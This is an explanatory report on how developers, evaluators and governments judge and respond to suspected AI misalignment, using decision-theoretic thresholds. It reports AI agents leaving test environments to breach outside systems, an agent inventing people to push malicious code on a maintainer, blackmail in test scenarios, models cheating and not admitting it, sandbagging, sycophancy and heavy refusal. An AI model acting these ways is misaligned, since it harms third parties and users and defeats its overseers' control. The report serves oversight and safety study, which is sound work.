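# Judging and responding to suspected misalignment in a deployed or rival AI model

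## What has to be judged, by whom, and what responses are available

On 27 June 2026 a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual network activity, and the staff on call traced it to AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. They advised that the run did not need to be stopped, OpenAI later reported. Two weeks later, agents from the same kind of evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

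When a model does something nobody asked of it, developers, outside evaluators and governments now have to judge how dangerous the behaviour is and decide what to do about it, with incomplete facts. A response is an underreaction if it is weaker than the evidence available at the time warranted, and an overreaction if it imposes burdens that evidence did not warrant. Both definitions depend on what the decision-maker could have known, so the outcome alone, whether a disaster or a quiet month after a shutdown, does not prove either one.

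### Misalignment, capability and propensity

A model is misaligned when it pursues outcomes or uses means that its developers and users did not intend, as distinct from when it lacks skill. Definitions vary in scope. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts any divergence from what developers or users intended, even a chatbot advising someone to walk to a car wash. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), uses a narrower definition, under which the system must knowingly cause harm against the developer's intent.

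On this account, a model produces harmful output "knowingly" if the reason for the output lies in the model or its training, where someone could in principle detect it, even if the model could not put that reason into words. By contrast, if a model tells a joke about death to a user who, unknown to the model, is at a funeral, the reason for the harm lies in the surroundings, and the joke counts as a mistake.

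People who have to act on an alert need a definition between these two. It can exclude the car wash advice, which reflects poor understanding. But staff can often see within an hour that an agent went somewhere it should not have, and may need weeks to establish why. A definition that requires proof of knowledge, or actual harm, would therefore apply too late to help them.

Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is how often it does it unprompted in a given setting. Developers respond differently to findings about each, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). If a model looks very capable at hacking or biology, the developer may make it decline certain tasks for the general public. If it lies or does things nobody asked it to do, the developer may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release.

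A model's capability and its propensities are poor evidence about each other. In *PropensityBench* (2025), a benchmark of what models would do under pressure if they had dangerous tools, general capability was largely unrelated to safety propensity. Propensity is also harder to measure. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) points out that most existing indicators add up instances of a tendency without formally modelling how it interacts with the situation. The paper extends item response theory, a statistical method that exam designers use to relate a candidate's ability to a question's difficulty. The extended method worked on four fairly tame traits, including risk aversion and a readiness to speak beyond one's knowledge. Systems with similar capabilities but different propensities performed differently, in predictable ways. These results are still some way from measuring a propensity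 to leave a test environment.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to make test results informative about other settings. A model that misbehaves in one test run out of a hundred could misbehave far less or far more often with customers.

A model can be deployed externally, to customers, or internally, to the developer's own staff and systems. Evaluation runs are a borderline case of internal deployment, and they show why internal deployment needs attention. The model behind most of the July breach, which no customer had ever used, was an internal research model running under reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

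### Why one behaviour has several explanations

Three other things look like misalignment from outside. Misuse is a person's deliberate use of a model to do harm, against the developer's wishes. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its safeguards forbid. People often use jailbreaks for misuse, but researchers also use them to test safeguards. A jailbreak reveals more about the safeguards and the model's capability than about what the model does unprompted. Ordinary error is harm that the model had no way to foresee or lacked the skill to avoid. Shah and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance.

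Suppose a log shows that a company's AI agent copied a customer database to an outside server. A user may have told it to, which is misuse. If the user had to disguise the request to get past a filter, it was also a jailbreak. The agent may have had the wrong address for the company's backup server, which is an error. Or it may have been asked to speed up a slow report and moved the data past the permission checks because that was the quickest way, which is misalignment. The log entry would be the same in each case, so to tell them apart an investigator needs the agent's instructions, its chain of thought (the written reasoning a model produces before it acts) and some idea of what its training rewarded.

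Evaluators can be confident that a model is misaligned without knowing the cause. Shah and colleagues discuss a model whose opinion of an argument matched the user's stated opinion 80% of the time. Human raters may have rewarded agreement during training, or part of the model may infer what the user feels, and this may influence its assessment. They concede that the two explanations may not be clearly distinct.

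The parties to an incident can also describe it differently without contradicting one another. OpenAI called its agents' actions in July "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the breach, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). Both can be right, because the agents were pursuing a test score by means nobody had intended.

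Distinguishing misalignment from misuse matters because the remedies differ and can conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, since an aligned system can still serve a person with terrible aims. They think this conflict is avoidable in principle. Still, a developer that mistakes misuse for misalignment and trains the model to follow its users more faithfully could make the misuse worse. Some cases involve both problems. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, out of the developer's control.

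The severity of a case of misalignment is a separate question. The CSIS primer uses a scale with ordinary errors at one end, persistent malign objectives at the other, and strategic behaviour in the middle, such as exploiting a loophole or concealing information to serve the task at hand. It places the worst known cases in the middle and finds no demonstration that deployed frontier models have lasting malign goals. Its evidence comes mostly from stress tests, which are artificial scenarios that researchers build to draw out bad behaviour. Agents that leave a test and enter a real company's servers are harder to classify as stress-test cases, although their motive, as far as anyone has established it, still belongs in the middle of the scale.

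### Who judges, and what each can see

The developer has access to the most evidence. It holds the weights, the training logs, the transcripts of internal use and the unreleased models, and it can question the staff who ran the experiment. After the July breach, OpenAI could go back through a training run and measure how often agents had probed their surroundings, which no outsider could have done without its help. But what one team notices may not reach the person who decides. Any restriction on the developer's product also hurts its own business, which gives it a reason to prefer the less serious interpretation.

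A competitor has the same access as any customer. It can use the public interface and read what the developer publishes, mainly the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model). Its engineers build similar systems, so they can design well-targeted tests and make good guesses about causes. But they can't check those guesses against the training logs, and they have no access to models the developer deploys only internally. The competitor also stands to gain if the developer's product looks dangerous.

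Third-party evaluators, which test or investigate a developer's models from outside, see what the developer agrees to show them. The best-documented case is METR, a nonprofit that has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. For a pilot review of a 2025 report, METR received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of the report on sabotage risk from the model Claude Opus 4.6.

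Access to non-public material can change a reviewer's verdict. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the section of an Anthropic report on AI systems automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the section relied substantially on non-public material, and concludes that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. One weakness was an internal survey about use of the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Readers of the published report had only a summary of that survey.

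The terms have since become more generous. Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as the company's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, and METR may object to those in public. Other evaluators get less generous terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish.

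Evaluators need this sort of access to tell an isolated failure from a wider problem. But it remains voluntary, and the companies choose their evaluators. Anthropic will directly fund the work of Accenture, a consultancy with which it already runs a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

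Governments also depend largely on AI companies' goodwill. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The document that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary too. Unlike the other judges, however, governments can compel cooperation. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A subpoena can obtain internal records that no evaluator has negotiated access to, but only after the event, when the decision to stop or continue is long past.

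### From closer monitoring to shutdown

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives the fullest list of possible responses, adapting incident-response practice from cybersecurity to AI models. In the preparation stage, the developer decides which findings will trigger a response and who may order it. The developer then monitors the model's behaviour and use, separates real incidents from false alarms and escalates the serious ones. If an incident is real, the developer can use one or more of five kinds of correction. The paper does not rate each kind for cost or reversibility, but both follow fairly directly from what the measures do.

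| Correction | Examples | Main cost | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block particular accounts; serve only vetted customers | Falls on those cut off, some of them innocent | High |
| Limits on frequency | Cap prompts per hour, end users or applications | Slower service, worst for heavy users | High |
| Limits on capability | Filter outputs; restrict autonomy; shorten the text a model can take in at once | A weaker product; some customers' software fails | High for filters; retraining is reversible only if the old version survives |
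| Limits on use | Prohibit high-stakes applications; cut off web browsing and other tools | Some customers lose the whole purpose of the product | High technically, lower once customers have rebuilt around the limit |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model; power it off; bar its return until an independent review; destroy it | Every user loses service | Moderate for withdrawal, none for destruction |

Which response will work depends on whether people are misusing the model or the model itself is misaligned, as two of the paper's invented scenarios illustrate. In one, people use a model to run a destabilisation campaign against a small country. The developer caps prompts per hour for everyone except safety-critical customers, tracks down the culprits and lifts the cap some months later. In the other, a model secretly diverts computing power from its other users to a task of its own. An automatic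 rule cuts off all but a short list of essential customers, but they keep receiving corrupted answers because the fault lies in the model. The head of the security team shuts it down while the executives are asleep. Limiting users is a remedy for misuse, but a developer dealing with misalignment has to restrict what the model itself can do or switch it off.

O'Brien and colleagues want a low threshold for gentle measures and a high one for severe measures. When there are too many false alarms, staff learn to ignore alerts, or the company withdraws a model unnecessarily.

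The scheme covers only models that customers reach through an interface the developer controls. Once the weights are public, nobody can enforce most of these limits. The scheme also barely addresses models in internal use, where the measures are different. For example, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model chiefly responsible for the July breach and delayed some of its training runs. Such steps slow research but do not interrupt anyone's service.

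### Customers who depend on the model

The main difficulty with shutting down an externally deployed model is the interruption to its users. A shutdown can break the applications that other companies have built on the model and send those companies to a competitor. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries it could cause serious economic harm or loss of life. They expect the problem to grow as more customers adopt a model and use it for more sensitive work, because customers, shareholders and possibly even regulators will press the developer to keep it running.

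Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model that made things up, after three days. Neither had been out long enough for much to depend on it. Withdrawal is least disruptive in those first days, when the developer also has the least evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

Hospitals, energy companies and emergency services have the strongest claim to uninterrupted service, but a misaligned model could also do the most damage there, so exempting them from a withdrawal does not solve the problem. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that such customers keep an older model, conventional software or human operators ready as a fallback. The older model may have the same fault, though, and the developer may then have to withdraw both.

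Contracts can help if they establish in advance that the developer may restrict or withdraw the model. A contract that guarantees minimum uptime, with no exception for emergencies, creates pressure to put a dangerous model back into service early. But even a well-drafted contract mostly determines who bears the loss. O'Brien and colleagues point out that customers may still neglect their backup systems, in which case losing access to the model still causes harm.

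## How strong the evidence must be before acting

Leaving a dangerous model in service may allow much more harm than needlessly disrupting customers by withdrawing a harmless one. A developer can use decision theory to work out how probable danger must be to justify withdrawing a model.

### The threshold

Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, meaning that it would do serious harm if nobody restricted it. Let C be the cost of restricting a harmless model, and L the loss that restricting a dangerous one averts, net of what the restriction costs. A developer that restricts the model wastes C with probability 1 − p. A developer that does nothing suffers the avoidable loss L with probability p. Restricting is therefore better when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

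p > C / (C + L)

Doctors have the same rule for treating a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic threshold, due to Pauker and Kassirer, as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. The two formulas are identical when L replaces B and C replaces H.

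Suppose that restricting a harmless model loses 1 unit of value and restricting a dangerous one prevents a loss of 50 units. The developer should then restrict the model once the odds that it is dangerous are better than 1 to 50, which is a probability of 1/51, or about 2%.

### What the formula leaves out

L is the loss that a restriction averts, which can be much smaller than the loss that a dangerous model could cause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of having a model in use from the danger of building a stronger one. A pause in development prevents only the danger from the stronger model, so L for a pause does not include harm from the model already in use.

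The definition of "dangerous" also matters. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that doctors can count an outcome twice if they define a disease by the event that treatment is meant to prevent. Suppose that one misaligned model in ten would go on to do 500 units of damage. If p is the probability that the model is misaligned, L is 50. If p is the probability that it is misaligned and would do the damage, L is 500 and p is a tenth as large. Both pairings give the same expected loss, but a developer that combines the smaller p with the smaller L counts the one-in-ten chance twice, underestimates the expected loss by a factor of ten, and so will underreact.

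The formula also leaves out harms that nobody has thought of. Grant and Quiggin argued in 2013 that if "most surprises are unpleasant", an analysis of known risks alone makes the less familiar option look better than it is. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) formalizes this. Precaution is the better choice if the weight given to unlisted possibilities, multiplied by how much worse the risky option would do in them, exceeds the risky option's advantage in the listed ones. It is hard to set that weight near zero for an agent that has just done something its developers never anticipated.

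Two other simplifications matter more in practice. The formula leaves out the option of acting later, and it compares C with L as though both fell on the same people.

### Strong signs and weak ones

Suppose that, in the invented example, 1% of models of this kind are dangerous, and the developer sees a warning sign that 80% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones would show. The sign is 80/5, or 16, times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is harmless. This number is called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by 16 gives odds of 16 to 99, a probability of about 14%. That is well above the threshold, so the developer should restrict the model.

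Now suppose the developer has only a stress-test result, which 60% of dangerous models and 40% of harmless ones would produce. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the probability that the model is dangerous rises from 1% to about 1.5%. This does not justify a full restriction, even if the transcript is alarming. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the limiting case, in which a procedure draws harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones, and so provides no evidence about whether a given model is safe.

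The strength of evidence needed equals the threshold odds divided by the prior odds. Here that is 1/50 divided by 1/99, or about 2, so a finding is enough if it is about twice as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a safe one.

If a developer restricts models that each have a 14% chance of being harmful, about six of every seven will turn out to be harmless. None of those restrictions would be an overreaction given the evidence available, but a developer that judges its rule by how often it restricted a harmless model would probably abandon it.

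The weak point is the 80% and the 5%, because nobody has figures like these for misalignment. For dangerous capabilities, Kaur recommends measuring a test against a reference model known to have the capability, and notes that developers often build such models but almost never report the result. The rate for harmless models is even harder to estimate. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds no standard method for turning evaluation results into probabilities, even in cybersecurity, where data on past attacks are comparatively plentiful. Estimating probabilities is harder for loss of control over an AI system because, as Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, there have been no catastrophic cases from which to calculate a rate.

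Rough figures can still be good enough to act on. If 20% of harmless models showed the stronger sign, instead of 5%, the ratio would fall to 4 and the probability to about 4%, which still justifies restriction. Restricting the model and leaving it unrestricted become equally good choices only when that share reaches about 40%.

### Graded responses

A developer can usually take a measure short of a full restriction, such as cutting off one of the model's tools or sending its riskier actions to a human for approval. Suppose this measure causes a loss of 0.1 if the model is harmless and averts a loss of 20 if it is dangerous. The threshold for taking it is then 0.1/20.1, or about 0.5%. The table gives the expected gain from each response over doing nothing, in units of the loss caused by a full restriction.

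| Evidence (invented figures) | Probability of danger | Full restriction | Cheap measure | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | −0.49 | +0.10 | Cheap measure |
| Stress-test result, ratio 1.5 | 1.5% | −0.24 | +0.20 | Cheap measure |
| Warning sign, ratio 16 | 14% | +6.10 | +2.70 | Full restriction |

The lighter measure is worth taking in every row, including the one with no evidence, so the developer should have had it in place from the start. Having that option also raises the threshold for full restriction from 2% to about 2.9%, because full restriction must now be better than the lighter measure as well as inaction. Between those two figures, full restriction is better than doing nothing but worse than the lighter measure.

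This arithmetic explains why O'Brien and colleagues want a low threshold for gentle measures. The case is stronger when a measure is reversible. If the developer can lift it within days of learning that the model is harmless, C covers only those days. Deleting the model's weights has a far larger C, because the developer can't restore them if later evidence shows the model was harmless.

### Why a clean test may prove little

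Passing a test is evidence of safety only to the extent that a dangerous model would have failed it. If 98% of harmless models and 90% of dangerous ones pass, a pass lowers the probability of danger from 1% to about 0.92%. If the model has already shown the stronger sign, the same pass lowers the probability from about 14% to 13%. To get it under 2%, the developer needs either a test that dangerous models pass only about an eighth as often as harmless ones, or about 25 independent passes on the original test.

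Kaur applies this to benchmarks with fixed prompts. The example is a set of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench. If an unsafe model would give a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts, and an acceptable model once in 2,000, the unsafe model would still complete the set with no harmful answers 59% of the time. Such a run has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, meaning it is 0.77 times as likely from the unsafe model as from the acceptable one.

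A clean run is more informative when harms are common. If the unsafe model gave a harmful answer once in 100 prompts, it would have a 0.5% chance of a clean run, and the clean run would be stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. Kaur calculates that at this rate, 915 clean prompts would be enough for a regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as a needless delay. At one harmful answer in 10,000, the regulator would need about 92,000. These figures hold only if the prompts are independent. Many prompts in real benchmarks are variations on a few templates, so the true requirements are higher.

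Repeating a test helps even less if the model recognises that it is being tested. A dangerous model that behaves well whenever it detects a test will pass the twenty-fifth test for the same reason it passed the first. Measuring the pass rate on a reference model that doesn't change its behaviour when tested would make the test look better than it is.

### Waiting for more evidence

The basic threshold applies when no further test is available. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes the two thresholds doctors use when they can test. Below the lower threshold they do nothing, above the upper one they treat without testing, and between the two they test.

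In the invented example, the stress-test result left the probability at 1.5%. Suppose the developer can now check for the stronger sign. If it finds the sign, the probability rises to about 20%, high enough to justify a full restriction. If not, the probability falls to about 0.3%, too low to justify even the lighter measure. The check is worth doing because it can change the decision. Compared with keeping the lighter measure, it reduces losses by about 0.35 units on average, roughly a third of the loss from a full restriction.

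At a 14% probability of misalignment, the developer has no reason to wait for a second test before restricting the model. A clean result on an equally good test would still leave the probability at about 3%, and the developer would restrict the model anyway. It should restrict the model first and use later tests to decide when to lift the restrictions.

Waiting for a result also loses its value if irreversible harm could come first. If a dangerous model could copy its weights to an outside server tonight, a finding next week would come too late to prevent that, so the developer has to act on the probability it has now. A short suspension can give it more time, but is not automatically easier to justify. Suppose 26 weeks of restriction cost 1, so one week costs about 0.04. If the danger is spread evenly over the 26 weeks, one week also averts only a twenty-sixth of the loss, and the threshold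 for acting is still 2%. If the danger is concentrated in the coming week, the threshold falls below 0.1%.

Economists disagree less about when to act than their conclusions suggest, because they use "waiting" to mean two opposite things. In *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), it means holding back the technology. A firm in their model learns about dangers both by scaling up and by letting time pass, but it cannot scale back down, so going slowly preserves the option of stopping if bad news arrives. In climate policy, waiting means delaying precautions. An exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) finds that this can be worthwhile when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, but that a large enough penalty for irreversible damage reverses the result. A developer that leaves a suspect model in service while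 investigating it is waiting in the climate sense, so the risk of irreversible harm is a reason not to wait.

Governments face the same problem on a longer timescale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) adds that too high a standard of proof leads to systematic neglect of some risks, and that tobacco and fossil fuel interests used the demand for more evidence to delay regulation. The paper recommends that regulators begin with rules that produce evidence. Such rules impose little burden relative to what they can reveal, so less evidence is needed to justify them.

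### When experts dispute the numbers

The threshold for acting depends on the prior probability of misalignment and the size of the possible loss, which experts dispute, sometimes by orders of magnitude. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) describes a forecasting tournament in which AI experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3% on average, while superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, put it at 0.38%. The two groups are closer on less extreme outcomes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, both thought a major AI-driven harm event more likely than not by 2050.

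In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that these probabilities present speculation as measurement. A product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus defends them in a reply, *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, arguing that explicit probabilities let others check who has been right. Checking forecasters' records requires frequent outcomes, which extinction does not provide, so the argument better supports forecasts about whether a particular model will misbehave in the next month.

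The dispute over priors matters less when the evidence is strong enough to lead both parties to the same decision. In this example, the two parties' priors for the invented model are 3% and 0.38%, about an eightfold difference, though the forecasters who gave those figures were answering a much broader question. The stronger sign raises the probabilities to about 33% and 6%, and both parties should restrict the model. The stress-test result raises them to only about 4.4% and 0.6%, so only the first party should restrict it fully, though the second should still take the less burdensome measure.

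The stronger sign does not justify acting for every prior and loss. With a prior of 0.1%, it would raise the probability only to 1.6%, short of the threshold for acting. With a loss of 5 instead of 50, the threshold would be 17%, and the same sign would again fall short.

### Losses without limit

Anyone who includes human extinction in L can make L almost as large as they like. With a loss of 5 million units, the threshold is one in 5 million. The rule would then require stopping the model whether the evidence is the strong sign, the weak stress test or nothing at all, so it would also stop models that nobody is worried about.

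Taleb (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, limits strict precaution to harms that are systemic and could end in total, irreversible ruin. The argument therefore does not apply to most product failures, but people who fear an AI takeover have this kind of ruin in mind.

A better reply is that L counts only the loss averted. If several developers are close to building the same thing, withdrawing one model may hardly change the chance of extinction, and the enormous loss has to be multiplied by that small change. C can also include a catastrophe if a pause lets a less careful rival take the lead. These corrections do not always bring the threshold back to a comfortable level, but they do mean that anyone who invokes extinction has to explain how this particular restriction makes it less likely.

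Another approach doesn't require putting a number on how bad a catastrophe would be. Gan examines a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, under which outside assessors would hold each company to a maximum existential risk of, for example, 1% a month. A second limit, on delay, keeps a rival from overtaking. But a constant 1% a month comes to about 11% over a year, and somebody still has to estimate the risk. Gan also finds that a regulator can guarantee that both limits are met only if safety research is productive enough, and nobody has measured how productive it is.

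In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner checked 88 environmental and health cases that others had described as regulatory false alarms. They accepted four: saccharin, food irradiation, Southern leaf corn blight and the 1976 US swine flu campaign, which cost lives. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks. In another third the science was unsettled, and their strict definition did not count such cases as false alarms. The study therefore shows that most accusations of overreaction do not hold up, but it does not show that precaution rarely leads to the needless restrictions its critics expect.

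### Who bears each cost

If the developer in the invented example bears the full burden of a restriction (C) but only a tenth of the loss, because the rest falls on strangers, its private threshold is 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%. The stronger sign brings the probability to 14%, so a developer that considers only its own interests keeps the model in service, even though the threshold for society as a whole is 2%. A competitor has the opposite bias because it bears none of C. Its threshold is zero, so it can call for a restriction without any evidence.

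A developer that sets its threshold for acting before an incident will find it harder to adjust its estimates to suit the answer it wants. Kaur asks developers to register their decision criteria before they run the tests. Vague promises do not have this effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores a developer's commitment to pause if it cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk at 25%, and recommends tying that commitment to clear thresholds so that the decision is unambiguous.

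A trigger also needs someone with the authority to act on it. Carlucci and colleagues compiled a generic governance structure from leading developers' published frameworks and other public documents. It included someone who could widen a model's deployment, but nobody who could narrow it. The companies may have such a person internally, but outsiders cannot check.

Outside judges can apply a threshold that counts everyone's losses. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a regulator uses the evidence so far to cap how far a firm may scale up in each period. This cap gives society the best guaranteed result even if the firm knows more than the regulator and cares less about the harm. The proof assumes that the regulator can see how far the firm has scaled, can enforce the cap and acts only in the public's interest.

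No list of triggers will cover everything a model might do. O'Brien and colleagues propose that some restrictions take effect automatically, for failures that happen too fast for staff to discuss first, and that staff be able to impose others by hand when the thresholds miss a problem.

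## Controlled tests by competitors and public institutes

Before a model is in wide use, most evidence about how often it breaks its restrictions comes from artificial scenarios that its developer has built and graded. Since 2025, competitors and government institutes have also run such tests on models they did not make.

### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house alignment tests on each other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of the safety filters outside the model because they would have interrupted the tests. The results therefore apply more to the models themselves than to ChatGPT or the Claude app, which can add instructions and filters.

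In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Anthropic's Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be aligned as well as or better than Anthropic's own Claude models overall, and no model from either company to be egregiously misaligned. In their detailed results, however, they rated o4-mini, along with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, as worse on many measures, including cooperation with misuse.

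Most of these results came from simulated conversations in which an AI agent built on Claude played the user, starting from 250 short scenario descriptions. A Claude model scored the transcripts, nearly always without access to the name of the model being tested. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with plainly harmful requests, such as planning an attack on a sporting event, if the scenario's background instructions encouraged them to comply. Opus 4 also gave some help of this kind, but usually only with a more elaborate pretext.

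Every model except o3 was somewhat sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In the worst cases, which occurred with all the models, a simulated user seemed delusional, and the model first suggested seeking help but began to encourage the delusion after a few turns.

Bowman and colleagues found little self-preservation that worried them outside a set of fictional scenarios in which a model has the opportunity to blackmail someone. In those scenarios, o3 blackmailed someone in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to modify the scenarios for these two models, so their rates are not comparable with those of the other models.

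OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in its hallucination tests, so they made few false statements but were less useful. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often and got more wrong. The tests did not allow web browsing, and all the models answer such questions very well with it. The Claude models also scored lower than o3 and o4-mini on one set of jailbreaks, but OpenAI's staff read the transcripts and attributed most of that gap to mistakes by the automatic grader.

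OpenAI also ran 13 scenarios designed to tempt a model into lying, breaking a promise or underperforming on purpose, 100 times each. Sonnet 4 and o3 did these things least often. Opus 4 with reasoning switched on did worse than without it, and about as badly as o4-mini.

The design of these tests often favoured the competitor's model over the tester's own. Anthropic had built its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults, and OpenAI had developed nearly all of its scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models. When a company adjusts a test until its own model fails, another company's model will tend to do better on it. OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models on scheming, so the Claude models might have done slightly worse on a neutral set of scenarios.

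Anthropic's software had the opposite effect. It was designed for Claude and passed tool commands as plain text, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6% of transcripts. In a separate test of covert sabotage, the Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attributed most of that difference to a set-up that discarded the models' reasoning between turns.

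Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools that same month over an alleged breach of its terms of service, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. The companies still exchanged results before publishing, so each could correct the other's mistakes, and each knew that the other would also publish a report. A company that tests a competitor without its cooperation lacks both of these checks.

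All six models are now several generations old, and the companies do not seem to have repeated the exercise in 2026. Bowman and colleagues expected such exchanges to stay a small part of their work, because organising them takes a lot of effort and each side has to learn to use unfamiliar models. They thought publishing test materials for anyone to use would scale better.

### Nineteen actions on the live internet

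The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, compares different developers' systems on the same tasks. In July 2026 it ran seven models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and it ran them without the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters meant to block hacking.

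On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. Within about an hour, staff had ended every run. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. The split by model follows from its figures:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
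| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm, though it said that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on someone being vigilant.

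Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine runs (21%), compared with 3% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol. Chance would be an unlikely explanation for a gap that size if the runs had been independent, but they were not. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts and materials. Most of the actions belonged to this single sustained effort, so the count of nine overstates how many separate times Mythos 5 went wrong.

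The lack of incidents in the other five models is also weak evidence. They averaged about nine runs each, and a model with GPT-5.6 Sol's incident rate would have no incidents in nine runs about three-quarters of the time.

How much the models are to blame is debatable. The instructions named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope but, as OpenAI pointed out in its account, did not specify what the agents could use the internet for. In some runs, a configuration error led the agent to wrongly conclude that the task had no legitimate solution. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, described the episode as the institute accidentally attacking other companies with the safety filters off. UK AISI accepts part of this criticism. It says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

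Still, some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. And whatever the instructions left out, neither the developer nor the tester intended an agent to pass a test by deceiving a stranger. UK AISI could not establish when, if ever, the agent recognised that the people it was deceiving were real.

Four days before the first of these actions, AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating attempted it, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. AISI defines cheating as going out of scope or breaking an explicit rule to reach the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted it in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). If every model cheats, finding that a particular model has cheated is little evidence that it is more dangerous than others. How often it cheats and how far it goes are more informative.

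### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

UK AISI then built a test based on what had gone wrong. The agent gets a difficult cybersecurity challenge inside a simulated internet, and the evaluators record whether it carries out a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software other people rely on. Nothing in the simulation reaches a real system. The developer's cyber classifiers were again off.

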